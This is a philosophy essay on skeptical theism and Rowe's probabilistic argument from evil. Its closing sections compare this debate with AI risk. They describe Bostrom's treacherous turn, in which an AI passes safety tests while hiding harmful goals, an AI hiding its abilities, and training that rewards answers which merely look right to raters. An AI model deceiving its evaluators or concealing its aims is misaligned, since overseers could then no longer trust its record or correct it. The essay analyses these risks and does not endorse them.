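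Assigning even odds also assumes that we can say what the possibilities are. A person who tosses a bent coin knows that it will land heads or tails, but nobody can list the moral properties that humans have never thought of. Philosophers call this unawareness. People can know that they are unaware of something, as when someone packs for a long journey knowing that they have probably forgotten an item. In *The Challenge of Unawareness for Impartial Altruist Action Guidance* (2025), Anthony DiGiovanni argues that people who want to do what is best for everyone are unaware of so many possible outcomes that they should suspend judgement about which acts are best overall. He does not think they can assume that the outcomes they have missed cancel out.

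If Climenhaga's argument for agnosticism is right, someone who refuses to say how likely the world's evils are if God exists cannot rule out that the probability of God's existence is zero. He adds that further evidence for God would not help, because it can change the highest value this probability might have but cannot raise the lowest. Plantinga's response to Tooley may therefore protect belief in God from one argument but make it impossible to say that God probably exists.

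Miller thinks that abstention would also undermine ordinary moral judgement. He asks how we can be confident that Hitler's acts were wrong if we cannot say that hidden merits are no more likely than hidden faults. This is a fair question for anyone who judges acts by everything that is true of them. But we usually judge people by the reasons they had. Hitler knew of no hidden merit that could have justified murdering millions, so an unknown one would not excuse him. A being that could see hidden merits might have acted because of them, so we would need to know much more about it before we could judge its acts in the same way.

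## Can unexplained evils be evidence even if our sample is poor?

By 1996, Rowe had given up inferring Q from P. In *The Evidential Argument from Evil: A Second Look*, he asked instead whether P makes God's existence less likely than it was before. Evidence can support a conclusion without being enough to establish it. A suspect with no alibi is a little more likely to be guilty, although plenty of innocent people have no alibi either. Rowe hoped to show that P is evidence of this kind against God's existence.

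### Rowe's formula

Rowe also changed how he read P. He had taken it to mean that no good we know of *would* justify God in permitting E1 and E2, but now took it to mean that no good we know of *does* justify God in permitting them. On the new reading, P is automatically true if God doesn't exist, because nothing justifies a nonexistent being in doing anything. P is false only if God exists and some known good justifies God in permitting E1 and E2.

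Let G be the existence of God, and let m be the probability of G before we take P into account. Let n be the probability that P is true if God exists. P can be true in two ways. Either God exists and P is true as well, which has a probability of m × n, or God doesn't exist, which has a probability of 1 − m and guarantees P. To find the probability of God's existence given P, we divide the first of these by the total:

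Pr(G|P) = mn / (mn + 1 − m)

All these probabilities are conditional on our background knowledge, which includes the fact that evils like E1 and E2 happen. Rowe set m at 0.5, which gives the following results.

| Probability of P if God exists (n) | Probability of God's existence, given P |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 0.95 | 49% |
| 1 | 50% |

If m is between 0 and 1 and n is less than 1, P always makes God's existence less likely. Nobody disputes the algebra, and it is hard to deny that n is less than 1, since God's existence doesn't guarantee that God's reasons are unknown to us. But the drop could be small, for example from 50 to 49 per cent. Whether P is strong evidence against God or hardly any depends on n.

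Graham Oppy, in *Rowe’s Arguments from Evil*, says that almost no one is happy with Rowe's value for m. Rowe meant 0.5 to represent having no opinion about God, but Oppy thinks it represents a definite opinion, that the evidence for each side is equally good. Someone who set m at 0.9 and n at 0.5 would still think God's existence 82 per cent likely after considering P. The value of m affects this final probability, but P counts against God to the same degree whatever m is, because it always multiplies the odds of God's existence by n.

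### How likely is it that God's reasons are unknown?

If God exists and would permit such evils only for the sake of some good, then some good justifies God in permitting E1 and E2. In that case, P is true only if we don't know of any such good. So n is the probability, if God exists, that God's justification is a good we don't know of.

Bergmann objected in 2001 that Rowe has to show that n is not high, and that he cannot do so without denying one of the skeptical theses. Here, "n is not high" means that God's justification might well be among the goods we know. Bergmann saw no way to support this except by assuming that known goods are a representative sample, but according to ST1 we have no good reason to think they are.

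Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a library owns a rare book you want. You search the ground floor thoroughly and don't find it. If the ground floor has nine-tenths of the shelves, and the book is equally likely to be on any of them, the chance that the library owns it falls to 9 per cent. If the ground floor has a hundredth of the shelves, the chance hardly changes. Someone who has no idea how many floors there are can't say how much the failed search should lower the chance.

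You might still have a reason to expect the book on the ground floor, for instance because the librarian keeps rare books near the entrance. Rowe looked for a similar reason, arguing that goods which justify a person's suffering would probably involve that person's own experience, and that a loving God would at least comfort people whose suffering had to remain unexplained. In 2006, he conceded that the point about comfort doesn't refute the skeptical theists, since it remains logically possible that God would lose some outweighing good by comforting people. But this concession does little to weaken his argument, because a logical possibility shows only that n is greater than zero, and the argument works well enough if n is 0.3.

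Wykstra claimed more than Bergmann does. He thought that if God exists, we should *expect* God's reasons to lie beyond our understanding, which would make n high. Rowe replied that Wykstra had quietly switched from restricted theism to an expanded version. Restricted theism is only the claim that an all-powerful, all-knowing and wholly good being exists. Expanded theism adds other religious claims, such as that the goods for which God permits suffering will come only at the end of the world. An expanded version may lead us to expect P, but it is less likely before we consider the evidence, because it could be false even if God exists.

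For example, suppose that God's existence has a probability of 50 per cent, and that half of this belongs to an expanded version of theism on which P is certain. On the other versions of theism, P has a probability of 20 per cent.

| Hypothesis | Before considering P | After considering P |
|---|---|---|
| God exists, and the justifying goods lie beyond this world | 25% | 31% |
| God exists, and they do not | 25% | 6% |
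| God does not exist | 50% | 63% |

The expanded version has become more likely, but God's existence has become less likely overall. A believer who accepts the expanded version would need another reason to consider it highly probable at the start. Scripture is the obvious one, but Wielenberg argues in *Opaque Theism and Divine Testimony* that God's word is difficult to trust, given the amount of inscrutable evil in the world and what he considers the Christian God's record of deceiving people about the future.

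### A pen in the pocket

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tooley argues that Rowe's 1996 argument fails for a reason unrelated to samples. He replaces P with this statement: "Either God does not exist, or there is a pen in my pocket." Like P, it must be true if God doesn't exist but could be false if God exists. So by Rowe's reasoning it should make God's existence less likely, although nobody thinks a pen is evidence against God.

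Suppose God's existence and the pen each have a probability of one half and are independent. There are then four equally likely cases.

| | Pen | No pen |
|---|---|---|
| God exists | 25% | 25% |
| God does not exist | 25% | 25% |

Tooley's statement rules out only the case in which God exists and there is no pen. God exists in one of the three remaining cases, so the probability of God's existence falls to one third, as it does in Rowe's formula when m and n are both 0.5. But Tooley believes the statement because he knows he has a pen, which rules out both cases without one. God exists in one of the two remaining cases, so the probability stays at one half. The same trick with the statement "Either God exists, or there is a pen in my pocket" would raise the probability to two thirds.

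The mistake is to use only part of what we know. Tooley thinks Rowe makes the same mistake and so violates the requirement of total evidence, which is roughly that we should base the probability of a claim on all our evidence. On its new reading, P is equivalent to "Either God does not exist, or no known good would justify God in permitting E1 and E2". We believe this because we have gone through the goods we know and concluded that none of them *would* justify God. That conclusion is the old P, which Tooley calls P\*, and it is more informative than the new P. But Rowe's formula doesn't apply to P\*, because P\* isn't automatically true if there is no God. Even then, a known good might be great enough that it would justify God if he existed.

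Tooley is right about the formula, but it seems possible to repair the argument. Let n now be the probability of P\* if God exists, and let q be its probability if God doesn't exist. The formula becomes:

Pr(G|P\*) = mn / (mn + (1 − m)q)

P\* is evidence against God's existence if q is greater than n. The pen is equally likely whether or not God exists, so q equals n and the probability that God exists doesn't change. But we have a reason to expect q and n to differ for P\*. If God exists and permits these evils, some good must justify God in permitting them, and we might know of it, whereas if God doesn't exist, there may be no such good.

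Suppose that if God doesn't exist, there is a 20 per cent chance that some good would be enough to justify God. Suppose also that if there is such a good, we have a 50 per cent chance of knowing it. Then n is 0.5 and q is 0.9, and the probability of God's existence falls from 50 to about 36 per cent. Rowe's formula gave 33 per cent, so using all the evidence weakens his argument only slightly. But if our chance of knowing the good is only 1 per cent, the probability of God's existence stays just below 50 per cent. The repaired argument can therefore overcome Tooley's objection, but Rowe still has to answer Bergmann's.

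### Would any amount of suffering be enough?

In his exchanges with Bergmann and Howard-Snyder in 2001, Rowe objected that on their view no amount of suffering could count against God. Even if the life of every person and animal were nothing but agony from birth to death, he argued, they would still have to say we couldn't infer that God probably doesn't exist. Rowe found this very hard to believe. Wykstra had noticed a "persistent intuition", among believers as well as unbelievers, that suffering we can't explain counts against God in some sense. He thought the intuition was mistaken, but Rowe thought it was correct.

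One answer is to deny that skeptical theism has this consequence. Climenhaga quotes Hendricks as saying that skeptical theism is compatible with knowing that God would have no reason to perform some action. ST1 concerns only whether we can find this out by generalising from known goods. In a world of unbroken agony, perhaps people could simply see that no good being was in charge, much as most of us can see that torturing someone for fun is wrong without listing all the goods. But a critic may claim to see the same thing when thinking about the fawn, and the skeptical theist would have to explain why the critic is wrong.

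Other skeptical theists, such as Timothy Perrine and Wykstra, claim only that their position weakens *many* arguments from evil. Wykstra wrote in 1984 that the world's suffering was not even weak evidence against God, but he later called that claim "reckless". A third option is to accept the consequence and say that creatures who had known nothing but agony would be in no position to judge what might justify their suffering, because their sample of goods would be even poorer than ours. This is consistent, but it will persuade few people who share Rowe's intuition.

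Simek tests the first kind of answer with a world in which every evil is a brutally violent act against a child. Most people would say that such a world is very unlikely if God exists. Simek thinks they would say so because each of the acts seems unlikely if God exists. If E1, E2 and so on now stand for the separate evils that make up E, and T for the existence of God, the probability of the whole collection is:

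Pr(E|T) = Pr(E1|T) × Pr(E2|E1 and T) × Pr(E3|E1, E2 and T) × ...

If we know nothing about any of the numbers on the right, it is hard to see how we could know that their product is small. A skeptical theist might reply that we sometimes know something about a whole without learning it from the parts. Someone who writes a long book may believe every sentence in it and still expect it to contain a mistake, because all their earlier books did. Simek answers that the writer has separate evidence about whole books. To have similar evidence about whole worlds, the skeptical theist would need some account of why God would or wouldn't create a world like this one, which would be at least the beginning of a theodicy.

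Very slight knowledge of the separate numbers would be enough for Rowe. Suppose that each act of violence, given the ones before it, is 1 per cent less likely if God exists than if God doesn't. After 1,000 such acts, the whole series is about 23,000 times less likely if God exists. A skeptical theist can avoid this result either by refusing to make even that slight comparison or by supposing that whatever justified God in permitting the first few acts also justifies permitting the rest, so that the later ones are no more surprising if God exists than if God doesn't.

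### An indifferent cause

In 1989, the philosopher Paul Draper compared theism with what he called the hypothesis of indifference, which holds that the nature and condition of sentient beings on earth don't result from benevolent or malevolent actions by any non-human person. He asked which of the two would better lead us to expect the pleasure and pain we observe, not whether God's reasons are among the goods we know.

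As Climenhaga explains the argument, living things tend to aim at survival and reproduction. Most pain either serves those aims or is a side effect of evolution selecting for them. The pain of a burn makes a fawn pull away from a flame, and the same nerves keep causing pain when the fawn is too badly burned to recover. This pattern of pain is unsurprising if nobody designed the fawn or looks after it, but more surprising if God exists, because we would expect God to avoid intrinsically bad states of affairs as far as possible.

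Rowe took it for granted that E1 and E2 happen, and used only our failure to find a good that justifies them as evidence. Draper uses the suffering itself. In *Where skeptical theism fails, skeptical atheism prevails*, he defines evidence against theism as a fact that is more likely if theism is false than if it is true, and strong evidence as a fact that is many times more likely. If theism and indifference start out equally likely and can't both be true, and the suffering we see is five times as likely on indifference as on theism, then the probability that God exists is at most one sixth.

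In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Tooley questions whether theism and the hypothesis of indifference exclude each other, since God might have created a neutral environment, let evolution take its course and never intervened. He also doubts that indifference is at least as likely as theism at the start, because the hypothesis generalises about all non-human persons. He suggests avoiding both problems by comparing God with a creator who is equally powerful and knowledgeable but doesn't care about anyone's pain or pleasure. Such a creator would explain the world's mixture of good and bad as it appears, whereas a theist has to suppose that there are also moral properties we don't know of, distributed so that the appearance misleads us.

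Tooley also applies the requirement of total evidence to Draper's argument. Some people have experiences that seem to be of a loving God, and these may be more likely if God exists. Once we include them, it is much less clear that our evidence as a whole favours indifference. So Draper's argument could show that suffering is evidence against God without showing that God probably doesn't exist.

Skeptical theists such as Bergmann and the philosopher Peter van Inwagen reply that we can't make even Draper's comparison, because we can't tell whether the world's suffering is what we should expect if God exists. Draper could answer with Tooley's symmetry principle that God is as likely to have unknown reasons for preventing pain as for permitting it, but skeptical theists would refuse, as Plantinga did, to treat the two as equally likely.

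### Does ignorance protect a hypothesis?

A hypothesis may already have failed even if nobody can tell what it predicts. Suppose a forecaster has written today's forecast in a language that nobody else can read, and it has rained all day. We can't tell whether the forecast was right, so the forecaster isn't entitled to say that the rain hasn't refuted it unless someone can translate it.

Climenhaga makes the same kind of point about evil. If the probability of the world's evils given God could be anything from 0 to 1, the most that follows is that we don't know whether evil is evidence against God. It doesn't follow that evil isn't evidence against God, as he quotes Rea as saying, or that it provides no reason for atheism, as he quotes Howard-Snyder and Bergmann as saying. In *Grounds for Belief in God Aside*, Howard-Snyder and Bergmann (2001) ask whether evil makes atheism more reasonable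 than theism if we rely only on what believers and unbelievers both know. Complete ignorance about what God would permit would prevent them from answering either "yes" or "no".

It would also leave a believer vulnerable to Climenhaga's argument for agnosticism. A theist might reply that Plantinga has shown God and evil to be logically compatible, so the probability of the world's evils given God can't be zero. Climenhaga answers that this probability could still be as close to zero as we like, in which case the probability of God's existence would be close to zero too.

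A more general reply is that we often recognise things without knowing how likely our evidence was. I may see a friend across the street in a hat I have never seen before. I couldn't say how likely she was to wear it, but I can see her face, and it would be absurd to become agnostic about who she is. However, I do know something about that probability. People buy new hats, so it isn't as low as one in a billion, and seeing her face easily outweighs any doubt the hat creates.

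The skeptical theist could claim equally modest knowledge about God, for example that evils like ours are at least one hundredth as likely if God exists as they are if God doesn't. These evils could then reduce the odds of God's existence by at most a factor of 100. If those odds were even at the start, and the rest of our evidence were 1,000 times more likely if God exists, they would end up at least ten to one in God's favour. Rowe and Draper could fairly ask how anyone knows that the ratio is at least one hundredth, and whether the same knowledge shows that it is less than one.

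## Must a good that justifies someone's suffering be one that person could recognise?

Ten years before he published his formula, Rowe had suggested a reason to think that people would know of God's reasons. Nobody can survey all possible goods, but perhaps only certain kinds of good could justify God in permitting a person's agony, and perhaps people know those kinds well. In simplified words, his argument in *The Empirical Argument from Evil* (1986) is this:

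1. It is normally wrong to permit someone's intense, involuntary suffering for the sake of a good in which that person has no significant part.
2. So if God exists, the goods for which God permits much human suffering include good experiences of the people who suffer.
3. Human experience is something we know about.
4. So if God exists, we probably know of many of the goods for which God permits human suffering.

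If the argument succeeds, we should be surprised to find no justifying good among those we know, so Rowe's n would be low and P would be strong evidence against God. ST1 would also matter much less, because we would need a representative sample only of the goods the sufferer could recognise, just as a pollster who wants to know how dentists will vote needs a good sample only of dentists.

### May God use one person to benefit another?

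Rowe starts from the idea that nobody may use people merely for the benefit of others. A hospital that withheld pain relief from one patient to learn something useful to a thousand others would wrong that patient, however much the others gained. Tooley defended a stricter rule in 1991. Kraay (2007) quotes him in *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence* as holding that an all-powerful and all-knowing being may allow an innocent individual to suffer only if the suffering will benefit that individual, or is likely enough to do so.

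Many theists accept some rule of this kind. Kraay lists Alston, Marilyn Adams and Eleonore Stump among them, though van Inwagen has doubts and Swinburne favours a more general restriction. The rule has exceptions for human beings. A paramedic who leaves a man in pain with a broken leg to treat two people who are bleeding to death does him no wrong, because the paramedic can't be in two places at once. An all-powerful being would face such a choice only if helping everyone were logically impossible, so the rule seems more plausible for God than for us.

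Even so, it allows for mixed reasons. Rowe requires the sufferer to have a significant part in the good, but others may gain too, and Kraay points out that a complete justification might combine goods for the sufferer with goods for others. Suppose some suffering has a weight of -100, the sufferer gains a familiar good worth +40, and others gain an unknown good worth +80. The total is +20, but we would see only the +40 and rightly conclude that it was not enough.

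The sufferer's gain might also be compensation and not the reason for the suffering. Someone in a painful drug trial may be paid generously and understand the value of money, but the purpose of the trial may be a discovery in biochemistry that they could never follow. Rowe's rule excludes this arrangement because it requires the suffering to be necessary for the good that the sufferer shares in. A theist could reply that God does not merely use people if they end up far better off. If that makes the arrangement fair, we can learn nothing about why God permitted the suffering from a familiar benefit to the sufferer.

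Not every benefit involves a good experience. A vaccinated child, for example, benefits by avoiding a disease that she never feels. If suffering could protect a person from some evil that humans have never thought of, that person would benefit without enjoying anything, and we might not find the reason for the suffering anywhere in human experience.

### Do we know the range of human experience?

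Bergmann's main reply concerns the claim that human experience is something we know about. He modifies ST1 to fit the narrower population, and calls the result ST1\*. In simplified words, it is this:

ST1\* is the claim that we have no good reason to think the goods of human experience we know of are a representative sample of all possible goods of human experience.

People can know a kind of thing well without knowing many examples of it. A monk who sang plainchant in the year 800 knew what music was but had no idea what a symphony was. Likewise, the person in Bergmann's example was familiar with pleasure, though their greatest pleasure was the absence of pain.

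Rowe has a further argument that ST1\* does not answer. In 2006, he repeated that once such goods occur, we have reason to think we would know of them, because they involve the people who suffered. This argument relies on testimony rather than sampling. Vast numbers of people have survived terrible suffering, and if many of them had later received some great and unfamiliar good because of it, we would expect to have heard about it.

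That seems right for survivors, but the girl in Flint did not survive. If her murder made some good experience of hers possible, she must have it after her death, when nobody can ask her about it. Rowe counts the claim that such goods come in another life as an addition to restricted theism, but his own rule implies it in her case. If God had to provide a good for her, and she received none before she died, God's existence implies that she will live again. So the argument from testimony is weakest in one of the two cases that Rowe made famous.

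Tooley thinks the need for an afterlife counts against God. If God's justification depends on people surviving death, and we have good evidence that they don't, then God probably has no justification. Kraay replies that this repeats the disputed inference, because it concludes that there is no compensation after death from the fact that we don't know of any.

The reply doesn't address all the evidence Tooley could cite. Brain damage can destroy memory and impair thought, which suggests that a mind needs a working brain. But this evidence is about what happens in the ordinary course of nature, and an all-powerful being could bring the girl back to life. If God's existence requires her to live again, nobody can consistently give God's existence a probability of 50 per cent and her living again a probability of 10 per cent. The rule against using people doesn't settle which figure should change.

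### Experiences nobody has had

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *Transhumanist Values* that humans have access to only a small part of the possible modes of being, or ways of living, thinking and feeling. In *Why I want to be a posthuman when I grow up*, Bostrom (2008) also argues that some of the "posthuman" modes of being that extreme enhancement might produce would be very worthwhile, and that it could be very good for humans to become posthuman.

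The claim that posthuman lives would be worthwhile does little to help Bergmann, because a good that goes only to other beings would not satisfy Rowe's rule. He can make more use of the claim that human beings could benefit from becoming posthuman, since the person who suffered might then be the one who gained.

Much then depends on what counts as human experience. If the phrase covers only what people can experience with brains like ours, we may know a fair part of it. But the rule against using people requires only that the good go to the sufferer, even if the sufferer has changed by then. If the phrase covers everything that someone who is now human could ever experience, Rowe's rule fits it better, but we have much less reason to think we know its range.

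Bostrom's claims therefore support ST1\*, but they give us no reason to think that any posthuman good would justify God in allowing suffering. An all-powerful being could presumably give a person a greater mind without letting anyone hurt them first. A larger range of experiences would include more goods that might justify the suffering, but each would still have to be necessarily connected to it.

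People also cannot always judge the value of an experience in advance. L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) gives two reasons: they can learn what the experience is like only by having it, and it may change what they care about. Someone without children, for example, may be unable to tell how good parenthood would be for them, however many parents they ask.

But parenthood is a known good, because other people have experienced it and can describe it. Paul's work shows what one person may be unable to judge, whereas ST1\* is about what humanity has yet to find. Paul's work more directly supports ST4, the doubt about the true size of goods. Alston argued similarly about goods that people can name but have not experienced. According to Kraay, his examples were writing great poetry and complete happiness in the presence of God. Alston thought we grasp such goods too poorly to judge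 whether they would be worth a given evil. Poets can at least tell the rest of us something about writing poetry, but we have no reports from anyone who has experienced an eternity with God.

### Can something be good for a person who could never want it?

Rowe could try to limit the unknown goods by saying what it takes for something to be good *for* someone. In 1986 Peter Railton proposed that anything good in itself for a person must be at least somewhat attractive to them, if they were rational and aware. *Internalism and Prudential Value* (Hawkins 2019) quotes him as saying that to deny this would be to accept "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good". If a good that justifies suffering must benefit the sufferer, and nothing can benefit people unless it could attract them, then that good cannot be wholly alien to a human mind.

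An example from Hawkins makes this kind of requirement attractive. Samia writes for a newspaper. Writing gives her no pleasure and leaves her depressed and drained, and she sees no value in it except as a way to earn a living. It is very hard to believe that writing is good in itself for her now.

Railton's condition that the person be rational and aware is more demanding than it sounds. Loeb (1995) quotes his account of a person's good as what they would want themselves to want if they were "fully and vividly informed" about themselves and their circumstances and made no errors of reasoning. No actual person meets this standard, so a good could satisfy Railton's requirement even if it appealed to no one alive today.

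A weaker requirement applies only to goods that a person already has. Hawkins holds that something can be good in itself for a person at a given time only if they respond to it positively then, have a lasting positive attitude towards it, or would respond positively if they knew about it. On this view, nobody could explain the murder in Flint by claiming that the girl was benefiting during the attack from a hidden good that she would have found worthless had she known of it.

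But the requirement doesn't apply to goods that a person might have later, which Hawkins says need not attract the person now. One of her examples is Maud, a religious ascetic who thinks that pleasure comes from the devil. If pleasure is the only good, Maud's best choice is to start changing her religious outlook, but an accurate description of the pleasures ahead would not tempt her.

Another example is Martha, an artist whose recurrent depression contributes something to the quality of her art. A drug would end the depression and slightly alter her personality. Her art would be much worse, but she could have healthy relationships and succeed at other things. Suppose this would be the better life for her. Martha could know exactly what it would contain and still feel no desire for it, because she cannot identify with the person she would become.

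A defender of Railton might answer that Martha isn't vividly informed enough, or that a life that does not appeal to her is not better for her. Hawkins doubts that any real human being could be in a position to reliably see every truth about their own good. That doubt seems fair, but the Martha example does not refute Railton, because Hawkins stipulates that the life with the drug is better.

### What if the person has to change first?

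Railton's requirement has to allow for some change in the person, or it would exclude most of what is good for children. Scholarship and political freedom don't attract a five-year-old, and no explanation would change that while she is five. They can still be good for her when she grows up.

But if any change to the person is allowed, the requirement excludes almost nothing. A powerful enough being could alter someone's brain until they took delight in counting blades of grass, or in the memory of their own torture. Their delight would not show that these things had any connection with what the original person cared about, so the requirement would permit the alienation it was meant to prevent.

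A compromise would be to require that the person could come to recognise the good through their own learning and reflection. Someone who learns Russian to read Pushkin comes to appreciate poems that once meant nothing to them, without anyone interfering with their brain. This version keeps much of the requirement's appeal, but we don't know where such learning could lead over a thousand years, so the good could still be one that nobody alive today would recognise.

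Rowe can use personal identity to set a firmer limit on what the good could be. His rule requires that the person who suffered receive the good. If the girl in Flint would have to change so much to appreciate it that she was no longer the same person, someone else would receive it. So skeptical theists cannot keep making the good more remote from human life without eventually breaking the rule. It is unclear how much this helps Rowe, because a person can change enormously and remain the same person, as a newborn baby does in growing up.

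According to Kraay, Tooley thought that no property could be morally significant in itself unless believing that something had it could affect people's motivation. He took this as a reason to think that people would notice if a familiar property was morally significant. Kraay replies that our beliefs might be able to motivate us without our being aware of it. We can also learn little from Tooley's suggestion about properties that nobody has thought of, because we have no beliefs about them that could motivate us.

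Sarch (2011), in *Internalism about a person's good*, argues against the idea that something can benefit people only if they are capable of caring about it. He examines five arguments for it by the philosopher Connie Rosati and argues that all five fail. He also rejects what he considers the best version of the idea, which is that something can benefit a person only if she would want it for her actual self under ideal conditions for judgement, and she cares under ordinary conditions about what she would want under ideal ones. Sarch claims that no substantive theory of well-being is consistent with this version.

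Hawkins also rejects Rosati's version, but objects that Sarch did not consider a requirement like hers, which covers only goods a person already has. She does not argue directly for her requirement, and says that philosophers' intuitions on the subject seem to conflict irreconcilably. Samia's case is persuasive, but someone could still hold that knowledge makes a life better even when it brings no satisfaction. If that is right, a good could benefit the girl without ever attracting her, and Rowe would have one less reason to expect us to know of it.

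### From benefiting the sufferer to being known to us

Three claims are easy to run together here:

- Benefit: a justifying good must benefit the person who suffers.
- Appreciation: that person must be able to appreciate it, at least eventually.
- Identification: we must be able to identify it now.

Without a requirement like Railton's, it doesn't follow that a person who benefits from a good could appreciate it. And even a person who could appreciate a good may be unable to identify it. Medieval Europeans could have enjoyed the taste of chocolate, but none of them could have named it as a pleasure they were missing. Rowe needs the further premise that we already know most of what human beings could come to appreciate, and according to ST1\*, we have no good reason to believe this.

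A good that we or the sufferer can recognise also need not benefit the sufferer. We can identify many goods that would not benefit the sufferer, such as the beauty of a mountain range that person will never see. And people can appreciate goods that go entirely to others, as parents often do when their children succeed.

We might also identify the good but miss its connection with the suffering, as ST3 allows. Alston thought human intellectual progress made this a serious possibility, since people in every age have been ignorant of much that later generations learned. Kraay answers that this general lesson does not support such a specific claim. It would be different if people had often discovered that apparently pointless evils were necessary for familiar goods that justified them, but we know of no such series of discoveries.

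In Rowe's formula, the strength of P as evidence against God's existence depends on how likely we would be to identify the justifying good. Even if that good must benefit the sufferer and the sufferer could appreciate it, we might have only a 10 per cent chance of identifying it. P would then lower the probability of God's existence only from 50 to 47 per cent. Someone could therefore accept Rowe's moral rule and Railton's requirement in full and still think that P was very weak evidence.

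### Goods for other beings

If the sufferer has a significant share in the good, the rest may go to anyone, including future people, whose lives may contain experiences that nobody has yet had, or minds quite unlike ours. People have often been wrong about whose interests count, so our list of those who could benefit may be incomplete.

The rule also does not cover people who lose a benefit without suffering intensely. Rowe's example of the fallen angels is one such case, because people denied eternal life would miss an immense good, but simply ceasing to exist would not be agony.

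The fawn presents a different difficulty, because Rowe's 1986 argument is about people. If the rule against using others does not protect animals, God could permit the fawn's agony for the sake of any good, for any being, and the argument does not narrow the range of goods that could justify it. If the rule does protect animals, the justifying good must include some benefit to the fawn, and our knowledge of human experience is a poor guide to what that could be. Deer seem to have few and simple pleasures, and it is hard to think of one that would require five days of burning pain, let alone be worth it. A theist who extends the rule to animals would probably have to suppose that the fawn lives again, perhaps with a mind that can enjoy much more than a deer's.

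## Does the argument carry over from God to a superhuman machine?

A machine could raise the same doubt as God if it knew of goods that people do not. In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, Danaher (2015) compared skeptical theism with an argument in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom argues that an AI system far more capable than people might have almost any goal, and might gain control of the future. He says that good behavior in a closed test environment would not show that the system is safe to release, because a system with harmful goals would have a reason to behave well during the tests and could act on those goals later, when nobody could stop it. He calls this the treacherous turn.

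Danaher thinks the two arguments have the same structure. In each, a critic reasons from how things seem to how they are, and the reply is that a much greater mind may have long-term plans that people can't follow. But the arguments block opposite inferences, since skeptical theists say we can't conclude that an evil is pointless just because it seems so, while Bostrom says we can't conclude that a machine is good just because it seems so.

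Danaher says this difference leaves the similarity intact, but it matters a great deal here, because the treacherous turn doesn't depend on unknown goods. An employer who understands honesty perfectly well can still hire a thief with excellent references, because the employer doesn't know the thief's aims. ST1 to ST4 don't cover that kind of ignorance.

Danaher draws two opposite conclusions and doesn't choose between them. One is that Bostrom's doubt is absurd, since it is a narrower version of David Hume's doubt about whether past sunrises give us any reason to expect another. The other is that Bostrom is right and people should be even more worried than he is, because a system might already be hiding its abilities.

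The comparison with Hume seems unfair. Hume's doubt, like Rowe's criticism (A), applies to every generalisation. Bostrom's is closer to (B), because he gives a specific reason to distrust the sample. A system with harmful goals would gain by passing the test, and there is no similar reason to distrust past sunrises. How much this matters depends on how often a harmful system would pass. Suppose a system is as likely to be safe as harmful, and a safe one always passes. If a harmful one passes 10 per cent of the time, a pass raises the probability that the system is safe from 50 to 91 per cent. If a harmful one passes 99 per cent of the time, a pass raises that probability to only just over 50 per cent.

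If someone accepts both Bostrom's argument and the skeptical theses, a machine's choices that look good might be a pretence, and those that look bad might serve an unknown good. In the extreme case, we could learn nothing about the machine's values from what it did, and our opinion of it would depend only on what we already thought. A theist may be able to accept that, if they have other grounds for believing that God is good. The people who run a machine have little evidence besides its design, its training and its record.

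### Could a machine explain evil to us?

*Artificial intelligence and the alienness of God* (2025) argues that an AI system wouldn't help us find out whether the fawn's death was pointless. Skeptical theism appeals to the limits of human minds, but even if an AI system lacked those limits, its workings would probably be as opaque to us as the causal structure of the world. On this view, God and a sufficiently advanced AI would both be alien intelligences.

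But people do learn from things whose workings they don't understand. Few of us know how a calculator finds a square root, but anyone can check the answer by squaring it. If a machine predicts that a dam will fail within ten years, people can inspect the dam or wait, but they have no similar way to check a report that some good beyond our understanding made the fawn's agony worthwhile. The article's conclusion therefore seems stronger for unknown goods than for unknown causes, although the article emphasizes causes.

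*Artificial intelligence and the alienness of God* also argues that people would need a relational understanding of why God permitted the evils, which they can't have if God is inscrutable. Someone hurt by a friend may likewise want to hear the reasons from the friend, not from a psychologist. With a machine, people face the more practical question of whether to let it keep making such choices.

### Where the comparison breaks down

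People easily slide from "far more intelligent than us" to "like God". *How much like us?* (2025) observes that people who describe AI systems in human terms tend to put them in a position like a god's, even though people made them.

God is by definition perfectly good, whereas a machine may have bad aims, or have good aims and make mistakes. Tooley sets an upper bound on the chance that every act in a long series of apparently wrong acts was in fact right. This bound is only weak evidence against a machine's goodness, because nobody expects a good machine to be right every time.

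God and a machine may also differ in what they have a right to do. Some theists hold that God, as the creator who gives people everything they have, may ask things of them that a stranger could not. *Creatures and creators* (2025) considers how the prospect of people creating a superhuman intelligence changes debates about the significance of God being the creator. If creating someone gives a special right over them, a machine has no such right over the people who made it. A surgeon who is right that an operation would help a patient still needs the patient's consent. So even if there were an unknown good that would justify God in permitting some deaths, it might not justify a machine in trading lives for it without authorisation.

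A machine's limits make it easier to defend because, like the father with the needle, it may have no gentler means. ST3 is about necessary links, but defending a machine requires only a similar thesis about causal links.

That thesis is much easier to believe. Kraay pointed out that people have no record of discovering that apparently pointless evils were necessary for familiar goods. But people have often discovered that unpleasant measures work, such as infecting someone with cowpox to protect them from smallpox. A machine better than people at science would presumably find more such connections, and people could often confirm them afterwards.

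A machine can also make a good choice that turns out badly. In *The algorithm and the almighty*, Madero (2025) contrasts the merely probabilistic predictions of AI systems with the perfect knowledge that many religious traditions attribute to God. Suppose a system picks a plan with a 90 per cent chance of saving 10,000 people and a 10 per cent chance of killing 1,000, and the 1,000 die. The choice may have been right even though no hidden good made up for the deaths.

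Danaher notes that if God made everything, every event is some evidence of God's intentions, whereas a machine's intentions affect only part of the world. But people can experiment on a machine, which they can't do with God and the forest fire. They can run a thousand copies of it, change one detail of a case and see whether its choice changes.

### Does training on human judgements close the gap?

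Today's language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and developers then adjust them using people's ratings of their answers. Novels, diaries and online arguments contain a lot of information about which lives people envy and which bargains they think fair, including much that nobody has stated as a rule. A system trained on this material probably starts with something close to the human list of goods. A strange choice by such a system is therefore less likely, at least at first, to reflect a good that no human has thought of.

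Training can also hide a difference in values. Raters reward answers that look right to them and penalise those that look wrong. After enough training, the system's answers will mostly look right in the kinds of cases that raters have judged, whether it shares their values or only predicts their ratings. The agreement resembles the catch in Eddington's net, because training has removed the answers that would have revealed disagreement. A superhuman system would also be most useful in cases too hard for people to judge, and the easier cases that raters have judged may not be representative of them.

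### Seeing a good and caring about it

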